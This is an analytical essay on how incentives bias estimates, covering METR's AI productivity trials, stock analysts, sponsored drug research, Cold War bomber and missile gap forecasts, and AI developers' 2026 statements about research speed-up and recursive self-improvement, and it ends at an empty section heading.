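People can misjudge AI's effect on their work in a way that favours AI developers, even when nobody pays them to. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of the AI tools available between February and June 2025. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

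METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI helped, so they had no obvious financial reason to favour the tools. They were wrong about them both before and after the trial:

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, 2025 | −24% | |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards, 2025 | −20% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
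| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers afterwards believed it had taken 80. The measured times also came from the programmers' own records, though the researchers had screen recordings for much of the work. The programmers could record how long a task took but could not observe how long it would have taken under the other condition, so the researchers used random assignment to estimate the difference.

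The forecasts by outside experts are a rough test of whether a stake in AI caused the error. Some of the machine-learning experts worked for leading AI developers, whereas most of the economists were academics or doctoral students. If a stake in AI had been the main cause, the machine-learning experts should have been less accurate, but the two groups made almost the same forecast. Both may have relied on earlier studies, most of which had found that AI made programmers faster. The test is only rough because the machine-learning group also included academics, and the experts were not randomly assigned to their professions.

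The 2025 slowdown is an outdated estimate of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that both groups were faster with AI on average, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because programmers who expected the most from AI were less willing to take part. Some didn't want to do half their work without it, especially after METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made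 their time hard to measure.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, seven would take 95 minutes each and three would take 20, an overall saving of 27.5%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 5%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its author chose values that lean high to explore what selection might have hidden, so the upper figure is not a best guess.

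The two trials show weaknesses in both self-reports and measured results. In 2025, self-reports were wrong even about whether the effect was positive or negative, and by 2026 the most enthusiastic users were not being measured. The errors in one trial also don't show whether self-reports are always too high, or by how much.

### Stock analysts

Programmers in METR's trial had little to gain from their answers, while stock analysts often have a lot to gain from their forecasts. Those forecasts are on public record, so researchers can compare them with later earnings and share prices.

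When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called an underwriter organises the sale. The same bank may employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy those shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) compared "buy" recommendations from underwriters' analysts with those from analysts at other firms, for US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Share prices rose by about 2.7% after a recommendation from an underwriter's analyst and about 4.4% after one from another firm, so investors evidently discounted the underwriters' recommendations. But the shares that underwriters recommended also performed worse afterwards, which suggests that investors did not discount the recommendations enough.

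In the cheap-talk model, listeners know the size of the bias and so are right on average. The investors Michaely and Womack studied seem to have known the direction of the bias they faced but underestimated its size, even though underwriting relationships were public.

The bias can be unintentional. A company may hire the bank that sincerely thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analysts will be too optimistic on average even if nobody pressures them. Michaely and Womack found that banks gave better advice on companies they had not taken public than on those they had. This counts against the idea that underwriting banks employ worse analysts, but we cannot use it to fully separate the effect of pressure from that of sincere enthusiasm for a client.

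In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied how employers reward optimism, following about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious house, but among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus had better prospects. Accuracy counted for less, and optimism for more, when analysts covered companies their employer had underwritten, and across the industry during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

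A career system like this can bias a whole profession through selection. It favours high forecasts over low ones, unlike the contest for publicity that Laster and colleagues modelled.

Incentives can favour high forecasts at first and low ones as a deadline approaches. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied forecasts that start too high and fall to a level the company can beat when it announces its earnings. In a hypothetical case, analysts forecast earnings of $1.10 a share a year ahead, then lower this to $0.98 just before the company announces $1.00. The early forecast supports the share price, and the late one makes an ordinary result look like good news.

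Richardson and his colleagues found that analysts' forecasts tended to start too optimistic and end too pessimistic. The pattern was strongest where the company or its managers sold shares after the earnings announcement, when they would profit most from a pleasant surprise. Managers can influence the forecasts through the guidance they give analysts, who depend on them for information. A generally optimistic temperament does not easily explain the shift to pessimism. Whether a study finds analysts too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on whether it uses their first or last forecasts.

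### Sponsored research

A sponsor can influence a result without anyone reporting a false number. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

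The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The difference must therefore come from something those checks do not measure. A company might compare its drug with a weak alternative, choose the outcome on which the drug does best, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. It might also mainly fund trials of products it has good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference would not be bias.

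Research on AI coding tools has a similar problem, but nobody has measured it as thoroughly. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviewed 67 sources, including 29 peer-reviewed studies and 12 industry reports. He warns that industry reports may favour their sponsors, citing GitHub's funding of research on its own Copilot tool as an example, and treats them as supplementary evidence. He classifies sources by who produced them and how, and does not estimate how much funding changes the results. A single research team selected and classified the sources, with no independent check.

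GitHub's study found that programmers finished about 56% faster with Copilot, a Google trial found a 21% speedup, and METR's 2025 study found a slowdown. Funding might have influenced these results, but the studies also set different tasks. GitHub's participants wrote a very basic web server, a self-contained exercise of a kind common in the text used to train AI models, while METR's worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The difference in tasks might explain the whole gap, although a company that wanted an impressive result could choose the easier task.

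### Small stakes and mixed causes

The experiments show that an interest can cause a bias, but they provide little evidence of how large the bias is when careers and fortunes depend on the answer. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, the two sides divided $10, and a prediction within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a $1 bonus. Higher stakes could increase the bias by raising the reward for a convenient belief, or reduce it by raising the penalty for a mistake. The participants also held their roles only briefly, while an employee or campaigner may defend a position for years among colleagues who share it.

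Field studies involve real stakes but rarely isolate their effect. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom set a minimum goal for a case heading to trial. The median litigator estimated a 70% chance of reaching the goal, but only 56% of litigators reached theirs. Their clients' interests may have made them overconfident, or they may have been overconfident about everything. In a separate study of cases where settlement talks had failed, 61.2% of plaintiffs won no more at trial than the defendant's last offer. That figure is weak evidence about plaintiffs in general, since those with realistic expectations would have settled more often.

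People in field studies may also say things they don't believe. In a study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to their own. Each side had reason to name districts whose salaries supported its case. Babcock and Loewenstein regard the answers as evidence of a self-serving bias, but Autor points out that the answers could have been bargaining tactics instead.

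Forensic psychology is the only one of these fields where researchers have studied the same kind of judgement both in court and under random assignment. The field studies show that experts on opposing sides disagree in real cases, and the experiment shows that this is not only because each side selects experts who already favour it. For stock analysts and sponsored research, the evidence of influence is a pattern that selection alone would not easily explain, such as forecasts that turn pessimistic just before managers sell their shares.

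### What applies to estimates of AI progress

People who judge AI progress are probably also biased toward their own side. Litigants, forensic experts and debaters all moved toward theirs, even though they were much less attached to it than most people who judge AI progress are. Assurances of objectivity should count for little, since forensic experts sincerely believed they were objective and were often wrong. This applies as much to a safety advocate or a sceptic as to a developer's employee.

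We can't tell from these studies how large a gap to expect between groups of AI experts. Suppose experts' estimates of the research speed-up had the same lognormal spread as the belief in the earlier example, and one group's typical estimate was 2.0. The other group's would be about 2.2 if the gap were as large as the debaters', and about 2.7 if it were as large as the biggest gap among forensic experts.

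The bias could be larger for AI. The forensic experts disagreed even though they had identical files and instruments with set scoring rules, while observers of AI have no such shared evidence or scoring rules. They also never learn the true research speed-up, whereas stock analysts learn the true earnings every quarter.

But the interests at stake in AI are less clear than those in the experiments. A plaintiff always gains from a higher award, whereas a developer's interest can change direction, so the work on analysts' changing forecasts is a better guide than the mock lawsuits. A similar study of AI could compare what the same company says at different dates and check whether its estimates shift when its incentives do.

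An AI developer's overestimate of AI's benefit does not prove incentive bias, since the economists who overestimated it in 2025 for METR's research had no obvious stake in it. When a developer polls its staff about how much AI helps them, their answers could be wrong for the same reasons as those of the open-source programmers in METR's trials, even if no employee owned shares in the company.

Researchers could directly test how much AI experts' estimates depend on who hired them. They could give the experts the same mock confidential file on a developer's progress, tell some that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator had, and ask both groups to estimate the speed-up. Murrie and his colleagues used this design with forensic experts.

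## US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies unintentionally came close to running such a test. The Air Force, Army, Navy, State Department and CIA examined much the same evidence on Soviet weapons and issued joint forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. The armed services competed for money, so they stood to gain from different answers. These interests were not assigned at random, but many of the forecasts are now public, and anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union built.

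Some historians see these forecasts as threat inflation, in which officials describe a danger as greater than the evidence supports, usually to win money or political support. Their main examples are the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s and the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In both cases, many American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in weapons that could strike the United States.

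### The bomber gap

Foreigners saw little of the Soviet armed forces apart from parades and air displays. In 1954, the Soviet Union showed a new four-engine jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison. An essay in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains how a handful of these aircraft grew into a forecast of hundreds:

1. At a display in 1955, the same 10 Bisons apparently flew past in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Ten was probably every Bison in existence.
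2. An air force can never put all its aircraft in the air at once, so analysts assumed a total of up to 40.
3. Such rapid growth suggested a crash programme. In March 1956, the agencies forecast 400 Bisons by mid-1959, although two years earlier they had expected only about 100 jet heavy bombers by then.
4. They added 300 Bears, a turboprop bomber that the Soviet Union had first displayed in July 1955.

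The analysts based most of this forecast on reasoning about what Soviet leaders must want. They assumed that those leaders needed to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would depend mainly on aircraft to do so, and would therefore build many bombers. They also expected Soviet designers to follow the American path from medium bombers to something like the B-52. But they warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

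The forecasts were useful to the Air Force. In June 1956, General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, which operated its long-range bombers, asked for an extra $3.8 billion a year for several years, on top of the $5 billion his command was already due to receive, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Strategic U.S. Bombers*. Much of the increase was for B-52s, which cost $8 million each. LeMay told senators that the Soviet Union would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson disagreed, saying he would have asked for more money if he had thought the Air Force needed it. The Senate still voted to add nearly $1 billion, according to The Press' *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956).

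Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, led an inquiry that heard 100 witnesses, according to *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. One member refused to sign the majority report. In a dissent that the magazine published, he wrote that the witnesses who compared American and Soviet forces considered the American ones superior.

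The services disagreed about the numbers too. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House by the president's son, compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. The 1957 estimate forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight) for 1960. The Air Force claimed that this range covered bombers alone, which implied a higher total. The Army thought the range too high, and the Navy favoured the low end. In the 1958 estimate, the forecast for 1960 fell to between 100 and 200.

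By then the agencies had photographs from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the U-2 photographed nine long-range bomber bases in June and July 1956 and none had any Bisons, though this did not prove the Soviet Union wasn't producing them. The 1956 estimate listed about 25 home bases for long-range bombers. If all the Bisons had been at two of these, a random sample of nine would have missed both 40% of the time.

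The president then stopped the flights over Soviet territory for diplomatic reasons, and from 1957 he allowed them only over selected areas. The Air Force tried to take over the programme that spring, but he refused because he preferred civilian pilots, according to a CIA history of the U-2 (1992). Because the flights were restricted, analysts had few photographs when they began the harder task of estimating the number of Soviet missiles.

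### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American analysts could monitor test flights, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where the armed forces would put them. In December, they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 internal review, which is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA analyst Howard Stoertz considered this the greatest overestimate of the period.

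The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history from inside the CIA.

The test flights suggested a slower programme. The Soviet Union had made 10 test flights from its main range by November 1958, and a panel of American missile experts expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. By August, the Soviet Union had made only 15 more. The panel concluded that the pace was deliberate, and analysts began to forecast what Soviet leaders probably intended to build rather than the most they could build.

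In their joint estimate of February 1960, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, U.S. intelligence agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging Strategic Air Command's bases. They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for so many, since enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. They forecast 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter trace the lower figure to the output of one factory and the higher figure to the output of two. But that spring, an exhaustive search of the evidence had established no production rate and identified no launch site apart from the test range, according to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*.

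The agencies revised their forecasts three times in the next 19 months. The August 1960 figures below come from the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Parkinson and Potter give the remaining figures, including the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s. A dash means that the Army and Navy recorded no separate figure.

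| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | — | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | — | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
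| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | — | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

Before September 1961, almost every estimate was too high. In August 1960, the Army and Navy forecast about twice as many launchers for mid-1963 as the Soviet Union turned out to have, the CIA more than four times as many, and the Air Force nearly eight times as many.

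The Air Force wanted money for bombers and land-based missiles, and high estimates of Soviet forces strengthened its case. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds, so they had reason to prefer lower estimates, while the CIA did not buy bombers or missiles at all. In Parkinson and Potter's view, the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

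The Air Force argued that Soviet leaders were seeking "decisive military superiority", not just the ability to deter an attack, and so would build as many missiles as that superiority required. The Army objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates. The CIA's estimators held that a lack of firm evidence for launch sites did not show that there were none.

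The CIA was strictly right, but the Army had the better argument about probability. If flights had covered a tenth of the land suitable for launch sites, they would have missed all of 20 scattered sites about 12% of the time, and both of two sites 81% of the time. Finding nothing would therefore have raised the odds of two sites rather than 20 almost sevenfold. CIA analysts had another reason to doubt that the missile force was large. They calculated from American experience that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of such an effort.

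The Air Force thought the other agencies were missing critical evidence, and it had its own extensive list of suspected launch sites. It used the list to brief the heads of the other agencies in early 1960 but had not given it to the committee that assessed Soviet missiles. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it. A working group then examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range and classed four others as possible, 12 as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative. One of the four, Plesetsk, later proved to be an ICBM site.

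### What the satellites showed

Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. In August, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the country from space. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a force he lacked. His word alone did not settle the matter, but that summer's satellite photographs showed two ICBM complexes and no sign of a large force.

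By September, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. They had assumed that the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM, according to a 1961 memorandum published by the U.S. State Department. That missile was reliable, but it was huge, needed extensive support facilities and could not be kept fueled for long. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

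Better evidence reduced the disagreement. In August 1960, the highest and lowest forecasts for mid-1963 were 500 launchers apart. In a 1963 estimate published by the U.S. State Department, analysts expected 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, a range of 30.

The photographs also supported one earlier estimate, of medium-range missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States. In 1960, the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for these missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961, they put the number at 250 to 300 and concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of the missiles than the agencies had thought.

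### What the budget explanation leaves out

If budgets explain the errors, the services' forecasts should differ in the direction of their interests, and on the whole they did. The Air Force forecast more heavy bombers and more missiles than the Army and Navy did. Its missile forecasts stayed high after the satellite photographs. In August 1960, its forecast for mid-1963 was 1.75 times the CIA's, and in September 1961 it was about 2.5 times the middle of the joint range. Better evidence reduced the Air Force's error but did not bring its forecast proportionally closer to those of the other agencies.

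The Army could also err in the opposite direction. In February 1960 it forecast 75 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1964, while the joint estimate was 120 and the Air Force's was 200. The Soviet Union kept about 100 Bears in service throughout the Cold War, so the Army's figure was too low even without counting Bisons.

But the State Department bought no weapons, and its missile forecasts were higher than the CIA's. In June 1961 it estimated 75 to 125 current launchers, compared with 50 to 100 in the joint estimate. The Army's and Navy's interests are also less obvious than the usual account suggests. The Army was seeking money for Nike Zeus, a system for shooting down ICBMs, and the Navy was building Polaris submarines, which could survive an attack on land bases. Both services could have cited a large Soviet missile force to justify these programmes. Their low forecasts fit the budget explanation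 only if they cared more about denying money to the Air Force than about promoting their own weapons.

Rivalry over budgets also cannot explain why the CIA's forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Poor data** explains why the errors were so large and why most of them shrank so quickly. The CIA's forecast for mid-1963 was 400 in August 1960, and 13 months later the joint forecast was about 100. But a lack of evidence does not by itself explain why nearly everyone erred on the high side.
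- **Unequal blame** can push estimates up, because officials expect more criticism for missing a danger than for exaggerating one. In January 1960, senators sharply questioned CIA director Allen Dulles about why the estimates had fallen. Three of the leading critics of the administration's defence policy, Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, sought the presidency that year. Parkinson and Potter believe that the hearing influenced the next several estimates.
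- **Assuming that the adversary acts as oneself**, often called mirror-imaging, helps explain the bomber forecasts, since American planners expected the Soviet Union to want an air force like their own. It did not always raise estimates, because the comparison with American construction work gave CIA analysts a reason to doubt a large missile force.

Some of the high figures were worst-case estimates in the sense described earlier. The Army doubted that the Soviet Union had any proper operational ICBMs in January 1960, but it accepted the date as prudent for planning. In 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief wanted the joint estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have as well as the probable one. The CIA's Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote that February that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had to because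 the ICBM was such a serious threat.

Disagreement between the services also depended on what they had to estimate. In War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), Stoertz recalled that their estimates diverged widely only once they had to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Earlier, they had been estimating the earliest date by which it could have 100 or 500. Forecasting how many it would build required a judgement about Soviet aims, which left more room for each service's own assumptions or interests to influence its estimate.

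British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence but reached different estimates, so assumptions mattered as well as evidence. Their ICBM estimates were more accurate than the American ones, but their estimates of shorter-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the period.

The record cannot show whether Air Force officers slanted their forecasts for budgetary reasons or sincerely believed them, because either would have produced the same dissent. Strategic Air Command existed to destroy an enemy's forces, so its officers may have expected the Soviet Union to want the same ability.

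### Underestimates in the 1960s, Team B and Iraq

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that US forecasts of Soviet deployments after 1961 had been too low, which would mean that budget interests do not always inflate threat estimates. He compared the forecasts in defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that even the top of the forecast range usually fell short. The Soviet Union had greatly accelerated its missile building in the mid-1960s, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

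Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that US officials always exaggerated Soviet forces, but it does not show that interests had no effect on the estimates. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the period, was resisting requests for more American missiles, so low forecasts of Soviet missiles suited him. The analysts may also have overcorrected after the missile gap.

In 1976, critics who thought the CIA was still underestimating the Soviet Union persuaded the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, to let outside panels examine the same intelligence as its analysts. The best known panel, Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. It concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. This was hardly independent evidence, because the organisers had chosen members known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions than the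 agencies did.

Several of Team B's claims proved wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new method for detecting submarines without sound, but argued that one might exist anyway, much as the missile estimators had argued about launch sites. Team B's defenders point out that Soviet military doctrine did include plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Its criticism of mirror-imaging was also reasonable, since the CIA had made that error when estimating Soviet bombers.

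After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than US agencies had believed. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after the 2003 invasion searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the earlier mistake had made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, though it acknowledged that the prevailing climate did not encourage doubt.

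Fear of repeating the last mistake could explain why forecasts were too high in 1960, too low later in that decade and too high for Iraq. Budget interests alone do not easily explain these reversals. But with so few cases, the pattern could be coincidence, and historians choose their examples knowing how each one ended.

### Why AI research is harder to count

A launcher is large and fixed in place, so two analysts with the same photograph can usually agree on whether it is there. Observers have no agreed way to measure the research speed-up, even with full access to a developer's files. Claims about Chinese AI progress resemble the missile estimates more closely, because they also concern a rival state that conceals much of its work.

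Outside observers of AI have one advantage over the analysts of 1960, because a developer can invite them in, whereas Khrushchev had every reason to keep the analysts out. But Khrushchev could find out how many missiles he had, while a developer may not know how much its own research has sped up. Even an honest developer could therefore give an investigator the wrong number.

Historians can learn about motives from the missile forecasts mainly because they know that the Soviet Union had 4 launchers in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963. Without those figures, they could see that the Air Force forecast more missiles than the Army, but not which forecast was closer to the truth. Nobody has comparable figures for AI research, so if forecasters disagree about its speed, an observer cannot yet tell whose forecast is furthest from the truth, or whether they are all wrong in the same direction, as the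 agencies were in August 1960.

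## What AI developers tell investors, regulators and the public

Observers cannot check a developer's claims about research speed-up directly, but they can compare the claims it makes to different audiences. If a company gives investors a higher estimate than it gives regulators, it is slanting at least one of the estimates, unless the two measure different things. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check this way because it addressed the public, safety reviewers and investors on much the same question between June and November 2026.

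### Six statements by Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. "We are not there yet," the company wrote (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*), but it added that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

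Anthropic wrote about the subject again in its August risk report, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and in the system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. It then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) translated the amendment's passage on research speed in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

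| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated | What the statement concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Essay | Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago | Share of work and volume of output |
| August | Risk report | AI has sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Research speed-up caused by AI |
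| 17 September | Post on pace | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research work, up from under 1% in February | Share of work |
| 22 September | System card | No sustained doubling attributable to AI | Research speed-up caused by AI |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Capabilities may advance faster than safety work | A risk, with no figure |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though no existing model has | A forecast about the next models |

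### Where the statements conflict

The large figures for June and September are compatible with the small one for August. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does this work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The 26% is uncertain, since Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work.

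The eightfold increase in code does not imply a doubling of the rate of progress either. If it represented eight times as much research labour, Cotra's square-root formula would make algorithmic progress √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. Computing power usually supplies half of the growth in capabilities. If its contribution stayed the same, the overall rate would be (1 + 2.8) ÷ 2, or 1.9 times the old one. The amount of code may also overstate the labour, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. Members of the public who heard only "eight times" would probably imagine a much larger speedup.

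The system card makes a narrow claim, which would remain true if progress had doubled for only a few months or for reasons nobody could identify. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the public a more dramatic account in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, whereas Amodei's broader term could cover any substantial use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic chose the wording of both statements, and they still leave different impressions.

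The November amendment is harder to reconcile with what came before. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic's October warning to investors that its use of AI in research might cause capabilities to outrun its safety work. In November the company went further and admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed. It also wrote that it might soon meet its threshold, based on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models, though it was still evaluating the underlying data.

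Anthropic's official conclusion about existing models did not change between August and November. But if it could overlook an acceleration as it happened, its earlier assurances were less certain than they sounded. METR had already called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company "observes or expects", so if it expects its next models to double the pace, it may already meet that part of the test. Anthropic could reply that "may soon" is weaker than "expects", and that the test also requires it to consider it plausible that AI is responsible.

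Nobody outside the company knows why it added the passage within a week. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, review draft prospectuses and may ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive drafts for signs of such requests, but cautions that some changes reflect new developments or management decisions. METR's October assessment of a roughly twofold speed-up may also have made it harder to defend leaving the passage out.

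In its prospectus, Anthropic has to reassure readers about self-improvement while promising investors its benefits. It wrote in the amendment that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to guarantee human control. Mowshowitz, who went through the October version on his Substack, thezvi, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. The plan is compatible with human oversight, because a company could automate nearly all its research and still have people approve the important steps. The two would conflict if human approval slowed Anthropic so much that it lost its position.

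### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has also described its progress in terms that suggest more than it has measured. In June 2026 it reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. On 6 September it said that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition concerns task length, so a system could meet it without doubling the pace of research.

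OpenAI's date of March 2028 could similarly be a prediction or a target. Daily Sabah presents it as OpenAI's prediction of when AI systems will be able to design and train their successors with little human involvement. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI calls it a target for building an automated AI researcher. A company can set a target to motivate its staff or impress its backers without expecting to meet it.

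On the day of the intern announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote, less conveniently for the company, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Alex Bores, a New York legislator, replied to such warnings by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI could sincerely want oversight and still object to particular bills, but the contrast between its public appeals and its lobbying is better evidence of its priorities than the appeals alone.

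Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were advancing more slowly than he had expected. This seems to go against Meta's interest in persuading shareholders to fund its very large investments in AI. But slow progress would also give Meta more time to catch up with the leading developers and would weaken the case for new rules.

### What high and low estimates are worth to a developer

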